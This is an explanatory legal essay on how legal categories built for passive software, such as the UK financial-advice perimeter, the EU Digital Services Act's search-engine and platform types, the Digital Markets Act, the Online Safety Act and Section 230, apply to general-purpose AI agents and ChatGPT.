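# How legal categories built for passive software fit general-purpose AI agents

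## What a legal category does, and why agents are hard to place

Under much of the law that applies to software, a court or regulator must classify a product before it can decide what the company owes its users. The product might be a search engine, a web host, a financial adviser, a broker or a medical device. Each of these is a legal category, a class whose members receive a set of duties, permissions or protections. Classification works well enough for products that do one job. But a general-purpose AI agent, which plans and takes actions with outside tools across many kinds of task, can do the jobs of several categories in one conversation.

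Specialists disagree about how serious that problem is. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in consumer finance for the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) concludes that the existing British framework remains sound and needs gradual adaptation. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) are more worried about the European Union's AI Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, they think the Act, which legislators drafted before agents came into wide use, suits agents badly.

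### Test, boundary and consequences

A legal category has three parts. The classification test is the question a court or regulator asks to decide whether something belongs. The boundary separates the answers that bring it in from those that leave it out. The consequences are what members must do, what they may do, and what protects them or their customers.

British financial regulation shows how a legal category links a test to duties and protections. According to Mills, the test is whether a firm carries out a specified activity in relation to a specified product or investment, and does so "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury draws the boundary, which financial lawyers call the regulatory perimeter. A firm inside it needs the FCA's authorisation and must follow the FCA's conduct rules, and its customers have formal routes to redress. A friend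 who recommends a share over a drink is outside the perimeter, and that isn't generally regarded as a gap in the law.

The line between regulated advice and guidance is finer. Advice is a personal recommendation based on the customer's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without telling a particular customer what to do. A service that lists the savings accounts with the highest rates is giving guidance, but it gives advice if it adds a single sentence such as "With your income and your mortgage, put it in this fund."

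Consumers often cannot tell whether legal protections cover them. In April 2026, an FCA-commissioned survey gave 5,026 users of retail financial services a scenario in which a general-purpose AI tool advised on investment options. Only 40% correctly answered that there would be no formal route to recourse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

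Categories also differ in their legal consequences, and the hard disputes are about the narrow categories with heavy ones. Under the AI Act, almost any agent counts as an "AI system", since the definition covers machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that an agent meets every element of this definition. But most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to systems in the narrower "high-risk" category, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent does not necessarily belong to it.

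### Five tests

Five classification tests matter most for agents, and each looks at a different fact.

How the law treats an online service often depends on what the service mainly does. Regulators use this test to tell a search engine from a social network, and the European Commission has had to apply it to ChatGPT. Liability for harmful or false material depends more on whose content a service carries. An intermediary carries, stores or finds information that other people supply. A rule called a safe harbour often protects it from liability for that information, usually on conditions. A newspaper has no such protection for articles it writes itself.

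Courts also ask who is acting. When a person uses a tool, the law normally treats the act as the person's. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, observe that UK law often decides liability by what someone expected, knew or intended at the time. A person who starts an agent may neither know nor intend what it will do. The agent itself cannot be held liable, because AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be sued. Ritchie and colleagues see this as a possible accountability loophole.

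Financial regulators classify a firm by the activity it carries out for the customer, whatever the firm calls itself. Mills writes that the FCA could regulate a bank, an insurer, a technology firm "or even a dentist" for the same activity. Product-safety law, on which EU legislators modelled much of the AI Act, instead classifies a product by what its maker says it is for. A system is high-risk under the Act if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. Medical-device law also relies on the maker's stated purpose.

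A test based on purpose and a test based on activity can give opposite answers about the same software. In the notes to *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the FCA states that it does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, and explains that they "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". That explanation is about purpose, but the regime's test is about activity. Fatchett (2026), a lawyer who advises on financial services, writes in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion deserves serious scrutiny. The objection has some force, because a user whose chatbot names the fund to buy has received much the same recommendation that an adviser would have charged for, whatever the developer set the tool up to do. It is also unsettled whether the developer gives that advice "by way of business", and Mills recommended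 that the FCA bring in lawyers to examine how that part of the test applies to general-purpose tools.

### Passive software and agents

Passive software fits these tests most easily. It waits for a command, performs a fixed function and leaves the decision to a person. A mortgage calculator does exactly this. The older systems that banks use for fraud detection and credit scoring come close, because many had well-defined tasks and behaved predictably once in use. A lawyer could determine what such a product was, and the answer would stay true. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the matching legal assumption that an AI system is a static artifact whose effects reach the world through a human user.

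An agent has four properties that passive software lacks. It plans by breaking a goal into smaller tasks and choosing their order. It uses tools, such as web browsers, databases and other programs. It acts on outside systems, for example by sending an email, changing a file or completing a purchase. It adjusts to results by retrying, changing its approach or handing the problem back to a person. Nannini and colleagues list these four properties and add that an agent carries out intermediate steps without a person's approval for each, which they treat as a matter of degree. These properties do not come from statute, and the AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues read the omission as deliberate, since legislators wanted a definition of AI systems that would not need revision every time the architecture changed.

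In an example from Ritchie and colleagues, a chatbot displays code for the user to copy and paste, while a software-engineering agent changes the project files itself, compiles the code, tests the application and goes back to make improvements.

How much of the passive model still applies depends on the system and its settings. An agent still waits for its first command but then generates its own next steps, so one sentence from the user may lead to dozens of actions. The fixed function had disappeared completely before agents arrived, because the large models behind ordinary chatbots can handle tasks that nobody designed them to perform.

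The human decision erodes by degrees. Mills describes five levels, named after the role left to the person, with examples from savings:

| Level | The person's role | What the AI system does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises the terms of a product |
| 2 | Collaborator | Compares savings products with the user's input |
| 3 | Consultant | Builds a plan for switching and asks for preferences |
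| 4 | Approver | Prepares an application or transfer for the user to approve |
| 5 | Observer | Carries out approved actions and keeps a log for review |

Mills then rates how well each part of British financial regulation works at each level. The Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for how their firms behave, works effectively through level 3 and reaches a "pressure point" only at level 5. For the regulatory perimeter, complexity increases at level 2 and a pressure point is already emerging at level 3, where the person still makes every decision. These ratings are one reviewer's judgements rather than measurements. If the order is right, the perimeter's problems start with generality, because a general tool will answer anything and tailor the answer to whoever is asking, and autonomy later makes those problems worse.

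Mills warns that sellers apply the word "agentic" loosely, even to older rules-based workflows with little autonomy. The old legal categories fit those workflows about as well as they ever did.

### One request, six steps

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose agent, "I have £20,000 earning 1%. Put it to better use." The agent then takes six steps, each of which looks like the work of a different trade: it searches the web, compares products, recommends a fund for this user, opens an account, moves the money and drafts a claim against the old bank.

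| Step | Category it resembles | Tests most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the web | Search engine | What the service mainly does |
| Compares products | Comparison site | Whose content it carries; what the service mainly does |
| Recommends a fund for this user | Financial adviser | What activity it does for the customer; what the maker says it is for |
| Opens an account | Broker, or a representative who signs for a client | Who is acting; what activity it does for the customer |
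| Moves the money | Payment service | What activity it does for the customer; who is acting |
| Drafts a claim against the old bank | Lawyer or claims-management firm | What activity it does for the customer; what the maker says it is for |

The example is realistic. Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in Britain, and expects consumer agents that monitor savings, switch providers and make claims or complaints. Regulators are already preparing for such products. In November 2026 the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that do more than provide information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

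Classifying an agent with a known job is laborious but possible. Nannini and colleagues go through common deployments one by one, asking what field the agent operates in, what external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. They classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk under the AI Act. An accounting agent may come under EU investment-services law if it gives investment advice. This method is harder to apply to the agent with the £20,000 because it had no particular job until the user typed the request.

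### How the fit can fail

Sometimes no category fits. The fund recommendation is the clearest candidate. If the FCA's position on general-purpose tools is correct, the user receives a personal recommendation without the protections that come with a regulated one. The law fails when the danger that led legislators to regulate advisers is present but the duties are absent. Being outside a category does not by itself prove such a failure, as the friend with the share tip shows. The transfer may raise a similar problem. Mills notes that payment frameworks assume a human approves the payment, but this user approved a goal and may never have seen the payment.

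In other cases several categories fit at once. Such overlap is ordinary, and it does not alone show that the categories are wrong for agents. A bank can also be a broker, and it then follows both sets of rules. Companies that supply agents in the EU can owe duties under the AI Act, data-protection law, cybersecurity law and product-liability law at the same time. Lawyers handle this by splitting a business into separate activities and applying the relevant rules to each, and they could do much the same with the six steps in the table.

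Overlap between two categories becomes a mismatch when they depend on contradictory facts. For example, an agent might list funds from comparison sites and put one at the top as the best choice for this user. A safe harbour would depend on the list being other people's information, while an adviser's duties would depend on the recommendation being the service's own. It is hard to see how one sentence could comfortably be both. Mills has a more practical worry about splitting up the agent's work: tests "designed for discrete roles" may become less effective once information, comparison and recommendation run together in a continuous exchange.

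An agent's legal category can also change during a conversation. The agent may start by doing roughly what a search engine does, then within minutes do the work of an adviser and then of a payment firm, without the company launching a new product or deciding to enter a new line of business. Albu reports an FCA warning that some agentic products may need authorisation at launch, while others may evolve into the scope of regulation. This evolution is slower, so a regulator can watch for it over months and tell the firm to apply for authorisation.

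A change in what an agent is doing is harder to handle when it happens within minutes, because some legal requirements can't take effect immediately. A duty to disclose a fee can begin when the agent starts to recommend, but the firm must hold a licence before the first recommendation. Proposals to attach duties to what a system does, rather than to the kind of product it is, would therefore help more with disclosure than with licensing. Under a licensing regime, the developer has to work out in advance how far any user might take a conversation, then either get permission for the furthest point or stop the agent from reaching it.

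## Search engine or platform: ChatGPT under European and British online law

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. That made it the first generative AI service in the law's strictest tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The label was debatable because ChatGPT converses, writes and carries out tasks as well as searching the web, and because legislators had finished the DSA before OpenAI released it.

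### How the Digital Services Act sorts services

The DSA applies to three kinds of intermediary services: mere conduit, caching and hosting. Article 3 defines two narrower types, the online platform and the online search engine. The definitions in this table paraphrase the adopted text published by the Council of the EU.

| Type | What the service does | Example | Closest part of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
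| Mere conduit | Transmits a user's information over a network, or gives access to the network | Virtual private network | None |
| Caching | Copies a user's information temporarily so that it travels onward more efficiently | Content delivery network | None |
| Hosting | Stores information that a user provides, at the user's request | File storage | Saved conversations |
| Online platform | Hosts information and also spreads it to the public at the user's request | Social network | Customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish |
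| Online search engine | Lets users search, in principle, all websites | Google Search | Web search |

Under the DSA, a platform is a type of hosting service, but the search engine's place is less clear. Article 3(j) describes a search engine as an intermediary service, yet Article 3(g) limits intermediary services to the three basic kinds and doesn't mention search. Recital 28 lets search engines use the liability exemptions if they qualify as one of the three, which leaves open whether they do. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, report that the Council wanted to list search engines by name and give them the liability rules for caching, but the final law left this out.

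The omission matters for a chatbot, because a service that isn't an intermediary cannot meet the definition of a search engine. It hardly mattered for the designation of Google Search, because nobody doubted that Google Search was a search engine.

All intermediaries have some basic duties, such as naming a contact point for the authorities, and platforms have more. The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the Commission has designated them. Under recital 29, only a service's technical functions, not the company's description of it, decide which of the three basic kinds it belongs to, and its classification may change as those functions evolve.

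### Testing a chatbot against the definition

Article 3(j) defines a search engine by four elements. It must be an intermediary service. It must let users enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, or all websites in one language. The query may be on any subject and in any form, such as a keyword or a voice request. Finally, the service must return results, "in any format", that contain information related to the query.

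ChatGPT easily satisfies the requirement about queries, since a prompt can be about anything. The requirement about results is also broad enough to cover a composed answer. It does not demand a list of links, as Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi point out in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in their own results, so a links-only rule would raise doubts about whether they count as search engines too.

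The phrase "in principle, all websites" is harder to apply. OpenAI's search feature relies on outside search providers and on material that partners supply directly, and website owners can opt out of appearing in it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that "in principle" leaves room for paywalls and opt-outs, and that Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. This seems right, because no search engine would meet a definition that required every website.

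But that argument covers ChatGPT only when it searches the web, and the model can also answer from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse would count this as search too. They argue that training compresses patterns from much of the internet into the model's parameters, and research on language models suggests that answering some factual questions resembles looking up a stored relation. The user has the same need either way and gets the same kind of answer.

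That reading stretches the text a long way, because a chatbot that answers only from its training has not searched anything, even if it serves the same need as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse also rely on recital 119 of the EU's AI Act. It describes a chatbot that searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and writes a single answer, and it treats AI systems as search engines "to the extent that" they do this. The recital supports classifying ChatGPT as a search engine when search is switched on, but it gives little support to the claim that every conversation is a search.

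By one count that Lorente and Gardhouse cite, ChatGPT uses its search feature for 46% of queries. That share does not rule it out as a search engine in EU law, because Article 3(j) requires only that a service *allow* users to search. Search does not have to be its main use.

The remaining element, that a search engine must be an intermediary, is the weakest point in the case. Conduit and caching services transmit information that a user has provided, whereas ChatGPT composes its answers, so it would have to qualify as a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts. They reason that anyone who types a prompt implicitly asks OpenAI to store it, because users can return to old conversations and the service must keep earlier prompts for a conversation to make sense.

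But this reasoning would make almost any website with a history page a host. Stored prompts also have little to do with what makes ChatGPT resemble a search engine. A better defence may be to compare ChatGPT with Google Search. Traditional search engines have no obvious place among the three basic kinds either, and legislators plainly meant to regulate them. If an imperfect fit doesn't exclude Google Search, it probably shouldn't exclude a chatbot when it is searching. The comparison becomes less convincing as more of the answer is the model's own text and less comes from the websites.

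### The designation and its duties

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2025, far above the DSA threshold. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said at the time that large language models could come under the DSA but needed "case-by-case" analysis, GDN Online reported. Classification took most of another year. In April 2026, OpenAI published a new figure of about 159 million, and the Commission was still deciding how to classify ChatGPT, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

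The Commission's public reasoning is very short. Its announcement, reprinted by the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. "Hybrid" seems to mean a mixture of conversation and search. The announcement does not explain which kind of intermediary ChatGPT is. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms on the same day because their users can spread content to the public, but it did not apply that reasoning to ChatGPT.

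From January 2027, four months after notification, OpenAI must meet the duties of the top tier. The main one is in Article 34. OpenAI has to assess "systemic risks" from its service at least once a year, under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism and consumer protection
- harm to elections, civic debate and public security
- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

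Article 35 then requires reasonable measures against the risks identified in the assessment, such as changes to the product's design. OpenAI must also commission independent audits and give researchers access to some data. It recently announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the company will have to publish a repository of those advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

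OpenAI had already partly accepted the label. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. The ordinary period for challenging the designation in court is two months from notification, and no challenge had come to light by early December 2026. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI reports 185.6 million search users for the six months to 30 September 2026, 54% more than a year earlier.

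Those figures cover only people who use search, because Article 3(q) counts someone who has submitted a query and seen information "indexed and presented" by the service. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT itself determines when a question needs a search. The choice made no difference here, since even the narrow count was more than three times the threshold, but it could change the result for a smaller chatbot with 60 million users, of whom 30 million use search. Some companies avoid the problem by offering search and chat as separate products. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* lists about 22.2 million EU users for its search engine and 0.6 million for its chatbot, Duck.ai, in the first half of 2026.

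### Search engine, hybrid or publisher

Specialists had proposed at least three ways to classify ChatGPT before the Commission chose. Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi wanted it treated as a search engine because of its function. People now ask chatbots the questions they used to ask Google, and publishers lose visitors as a result. Users click through to sources 95.7% less often from chatbots than from traditional search, according to figures the three cite. They also point to a December 2025 decision fining the social network X, in which the Commission took a "functional approach" to the word "provider".

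That precedent is weaker than it looks because it concerned who was responsible for a service, not what type of service it was. In their wider argument, Schaal and colleagues write that designation depends on identifying systemic risks, but under Article 33 it depends on the type of service and the number of users, and the risk assessment comes afterwards. Evidence that chatbots threaten the press is a good reason to want the duties to apply and may help to settle an ambiguous definition, but the service must still meet that definition.

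Lorente and Gardhouse prefer to classify ChatGPT as a hybrid of search engine and platform. They base the platform half on custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files. Creators can make these public, and any registered user can then find and use them. Publishing a custom GPT looks much more like ordinary hosting than storing a prompt does, since the creator deliberately uploads material for others to use. In their view, shared conversations don't yet qualify, because people need a link to find them.

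The argument depends on ChatGPT falling outside an exception in the platform definition. A service is not a platform if public sharing is a minor feature that cannot, for technical reasons, be used without the main service, provided that the company didn't build the feature in to avoid the rules. The DSA gives the example of an online newspaper's comments section. Custom GPTs only work inside ChatGPT, so whether the exception applies depends largely on whether they are a minor part of it. Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them. If the hybrid reading is correct, the practical benefit is that OpenAI would have to assess the risks of what its users publish as well as of what its search finds.

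In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), Bassini and Palumbo doubt that generative AI is an intermediary, because the user supplies only the prompt and the system produces the text. Intermediaries received special treatment because they had no editorial control over what passed through them. A company whose model writes the answer may be closer to a content provider, such as a publisher, and the DSA doesn't regulate publishers. In The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026), João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, sees ChatGPT as a search engine, a platform and something near a publisher.

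This objection is right about ChatGPT's answers, but it is less convincing when applied to the service. Under recital 18, the DSA's liability exemptions don't cover information that comes from the intermediary itself. The recital would be pointless if a company stopped being an intermediary whenever it supplied some of its own content. So OpenAI could have a search engine's duties and still be liable for what its model writes. Bassini and Palumbo themselves think applying the DSA would be useful despite the poor fit, although they would offer a lighter liability regime in exchange.

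The liability shield covers conduit, caching and hosting services, whether or not the host is also a platform, and recital 28 leaves it open to search engines on the same terms. This weakens a popular explanation of the Commission's choice, put forward by The Next Web, that the search label avoided giving OpenAI a shield that the platform label would have provided. Neither label determines who is liable for what the model writes.

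An unnamed Commission source gave a simpler explanation in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The source said ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can send you to a website if you ask. The conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is part of X. This is a sensible way to apply the statute, but it can put two very similar systems in different legal categories because of the product around them. The Commission's reading is the easiest of those proposed to defend on the text, provided it refers to ChatGPT's search function. The German researcher Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, also finds the classification defensible and says its consequences will depend on how the Commission applies it.

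### Chat without search, and actions for the user

The Commission's designation of ChatGPT is narrow, according to The Next Web, which relays reporting by Politico. The DSA's top-tier duties should apply when a user asks who is standing in a local election, but they may not apply if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, complained that emotional dependency and manipulative design fall outside the strongest obligations because they arise from the chatbot and not from the search engine.

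Vermeulen and Lemoine read the decision differently. They write that it does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that even if the designation formally concerns search, the duty to assess risks may extend beyond it. Neither side could check its reading, because the full decision was not public when they wrote in early September.

The wider reading depends on the phrase "and its related systems" in Article 34. A designated company must assess risks that come from how its service "and its related systems" are designed or work, and from how people use the service. The DSA expressly includes algorithmic systems but doesn't define "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. The Commission's announcement gives that view some support but doesn't settle the question. It refers to new powers to investigate the functions behind the service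 and, "where applicable, any related system".

Recital 15 supports the opposite conclusion. When a company offers some services that the DSA covers and some that it doesn't, the rules apply only to the covered ones. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. Article 34 doesn't apply directly to chat without search if that chat is a separate service, as Snapchat's messaging was, but it probably does if the chat is part of a single service.

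The comparison with Snapchat is imperfect, though. Recital 14 expressly excludes private messaging between people from the definition of a platform, but no similar passage excludes conversation with a machine. ChatGPT's functions are also harder to separate than Snapchat's. Users have one text box, and the system determines whether to search. A conversation about depression might begin with a search for symptoms and continue for an hour without another one. It would be odd if OpenAI had to assess how the first answer affected the user's mental health but could ignore the later ones.

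So the "related systems" wording probably covers the model and the interface wherever they affect search users' experience. That already includes a large part of ChatGPT. The wording is less likely to cover a long conversation with a companion persona in which the user doesn't search for anything, or a separate companion app from the same company.

The gap matters because other rules may not fill it. The AI Act also requires the makers of the most powerful models to manage systemic risks, but Bassini and Palumbo note that those duties concern the model before anyone builds a product around it. Some protections only make sense in the product's interface, such as showing a warning, ending the session or contacting emergency services when a chatbot detects talk of self-harm.

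ChatGPT's actions fit the definition of a search engine less well than its conversation does. Lorente and Gardhouse describe OpenAI's ambition to make ChatGPT something like an operating system, in which agents handle tools, payments and data transfers, and they present ChatGPT as a step from search towards that goal. Under Article 3(j), a search engine "returns results". An agent that looks for a savings account is searching, and one that lists three accounts is arguably still returning results, but Article 3(j) doesn't describe opening an account and moving the money.

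Article 34 could still apply to such an agent. A designated company must consider fundamental rights, including consumer protection, so a pattern of agents steering millions of people into poor purchases might count as a systemic risk. The company must also do a risk assessment before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks it has identified. If OpenAI added a purchasing agent to ChatGPT's search results in 2027, the Commission could reasonably ask for that assessment before the launch.

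Even then, the law would protect users only in a general way, by requiring the provider to study and reduce risks across the whole service. It would not license the provider to handle money, require it to recommend a suitable product, or entitle a person to a refund if their agent chose the wrong account.

### The Digital Markets Act: a label with benefits

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) classifies many of the same companies for a different reason. It aims to stop "gatekeepers", very large firms that other businesses can't avoid, from abusing their position. A firm can be a gatekeeper only for a service on a fixed list of "core platform services". The list includes search engines, web browsers, operating systems and virtual assistants, but not generative AI.

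A chatbot can still qualify under the DMA's existing heading for search engines. The DMA takes its definition of a search engine from a 2019 EU regulation, whose wording is almost identical to Article 3(j) of the DSA, except that a search engine has to be a "digital service" and need not be an intermediary. The hardest objection to classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA therefore doesn't apply under the DMA. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that designating OpenAI as a gatekeeper for search "no longer looks far-fetched", although OpenAI would have to meet a more demanding test than the DSA's count of users.

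The virtual assistant category may suit agents even better. It covers software that processes requests, tasks or questions and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Legislators had voice assistants in mind, but the description fits an agent that books a hotel through someone else's website fairly well. It is the only EU category discussed here that is built around doing tasks for the user. However, its duties mainly protect competitors and business users, so they would help a rival hotel site that the agent kept leaving out more than a customer whose agent booked the wrong dates.

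Being classed as a search engine can also be an advantage under the DMA, which requires Google to share search data that rival search engines can use to improve their results. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission adopted a binding decision in July 2026 on how Google must do this, and chatbots with search functions can qualify for the data if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine. A chatbot company therefore has a reason to want this classification under the DMA, even though being classed as a search engine under the DSA brings heavy duties. The two classifications are legally separate, but a company that told the Commission its chatbot was a search engine to get Google's data would find it awkward to deny this under the DSA.

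### Britain: a wider definition of search, and a gap

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has two main categories of service. A "user-to-user service" is one on which a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A "search service" is one that includes a search engine. Both must assess and reduce the risk that people encounter illegal content, and must also protect children from some legal content.

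The British definition of a search engine is much wider than the EU's. It includes a service that searches only "some websites or databases", as long as it searches more than one. A chatbot does not have to search "in principle, all websites", as the EU definition requires, or be an intermediary in the European sense. An agent that checks prices at a few shops could be a search service in Britain while falling well short of the EU definition in Article 3(j).

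In an open letter to online services in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom explained how the Act applies to chatbots. A generative AI tool that searches several websites or databases is a search service. A site on which users create chatbots for other users is a user-to-user service. This makes something like a public custom GPT fairly easy to classify, whereas Lorente and Gardhouse need several steps to bring it within the EU's platform category. Services that can generate pornography have separate duties to check users' ages.

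The Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search and can't produce pornography. A companion app may fit that description. The same boundary limited Ofcom in early 2026, when it investigated X over sexualised images that people had made with Grok. Ofcom could examine how X dealt with the images on its network, but said the Act did not allow it to investigate their creation in the standalone Grok service. Bassini and Palumbo describe a similar limit in the EU, where the Commission can act against X for the AI it builds into its platform but not necessarily against the AI itself.

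In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this gap by making all AI chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Unlike the Commission's remedy, this names the new product directly instead of fitting it into an old category, so regulators need not decide whether a conversation is a search. But "chatbot" is also a product label and may become outdated too. It might be unclear, for example, whether the term covers an agent that fills in forms and sends emails overnight while barely communicating with its user. The duties would also do little about harms that involve no illegal content, such as a badly chosen savings account.

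British competition law draws the line between search and chatbots differently. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to impose rules on how Google treats users and other businesses. The designation covers AI Overviews (the written summaries in Google's results) and AI Mode (which answers conversationally). It excludes the Gemini assistant, though the CMA said it would keep this under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews while still appearing in ordinary search.

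Gemini can search the web and write an answer, much the same combination that led the Commission to classify ChatGPT as a search engine. However, the Commission was applying a definition to a product, while the CMA was studying Google's power in a market. A chatbot can meet a definition of search without yet belonging to the market in which Google is dominant. As a result, the same question may come under the CMA's search rules if a user types it into AI Mode but not if the user types it into Gemini.

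## Host, speaker or product: who answers for what an agent says

The Commission's classification of ChatGPT as a search engine determines which risks OpenAI must study, but not who is liable when ChatGPT falsely tells a customer that a plumber is a thief. Courts usually decide this by asking whose words they are, which is the test behind safe harbours. Some American judges have instead treated software as a product, whose maker can be liable for a dangerous design much as a carmaker is liable for bad brakes.

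### Section 230 and the question of authorship

The American safe harbour is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*, a company that invokes it must show that it provides or uses an interactive computer service, that the claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of the information, and that the information comes from another "information content provider". Disputes about AI mostly concern the last requirement.

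An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that two parties can both be providers of the same sentence. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, reports that a court used those words against LiveRamp, a data company, over the dossiers on individuals in its online marketplace.

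Read literally, "in part" would strip protection from any website that corrected a typing error, so courts ask whether the company contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. In the leading case, *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a flatmate-matching site had no protection for questions that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, but was protected for an open comments box where users wrote whatever they liked.

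In March 2026 a federal judge in California applied the same idea to generative AI, ruling on the same day in two lawsuits over Facebook advertisements for Chinese penny-stock scams. The law professor Goldman (2026) compares the rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the ads. They lost because the scammers alone had chosen the lies. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text, and the judge did not let Section 230 block their claims. The scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta".

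The *Bouck* plaintiffs lost anyway in June. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the ads, the case was about Meta's own false statements to investors, and a federal securities statute blocks such suits under state law. A company that loses the safe harbour is answerable under ordinary law, but the plaintiff can still lose on other grounds.

Most commentators think a chatbot's own words fall outside Section 230. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the same view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), courts have also become more reluctant to dismiss AI cases under Section 230 at an early stage.

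Another analysis from Crowell & Moring argues the opposite. It relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court described the algorithms that recommended Islamic State content as passive and indifferent to what they carried. The comparison seems strained because Twitter's algorithms delivered posts that users had written, and the Court decided the case under an anti-terrorism statute without interpreting Section 230.

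Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, had not raised Section 230 when a mother sued it over her son's death. This is weak evidence of whether the law covers chatbots, because a company may leave out a defence for tactical reasons, such as avoiding a bad precedent. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to expressly exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Congress did not pass it.

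### The European hosting exemption

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for information it stores at a user's request, provided the host does not actually know of the illegal content and, where someone claims damages, is not aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the content, it must quickly remove it or block access to keep the protection. Section 230 has no such condition, so an American platform can generally ignore a complaint about a libellous post in cases where a European host would lose its exemption for doing so.

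Article 6 also leaves courts free to order a host to stop an infringement. The exemption therefore matters more for damages than for injunctions.

The EU's Court of Justice has added a requirement of neutrality. Since *Google France* in 2010, a service loses the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Bassini draws the line for chatbots between compiling other people's content and doing something closer to editing.

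### Three outputs

Suppose a user asks an agent about a local plumber, and the agent produces one of these:

| Output | Section 230 | DSA hosting exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from a web page that calls the plumber a thief | Probably applies, because someone else wrote the words | Uncertain, because the page's owner may never have asked the agent's provider to store them |
| A summary of the page that adds a criminal conviction found in no source | Probably does not apply, because the model added the unlawful part | Does not apply, because no user supplied the claim |
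| A hostile review that the agent posts for the user | Depends on who supplied the accusation | Can protect the review site, but the agent's developer isn't hosting the review |

An agent that quotes someone else's words is easier to classify under American law than under European law. Section 230 requires only that the information came from someone else, while Article 6 of the Digital Services Act also requires that a user asked for it to be stored. German law fills some of the gap. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine doesn't have to act until someone has told it of an obvious violation, because nobody could check every page on the web in advance.

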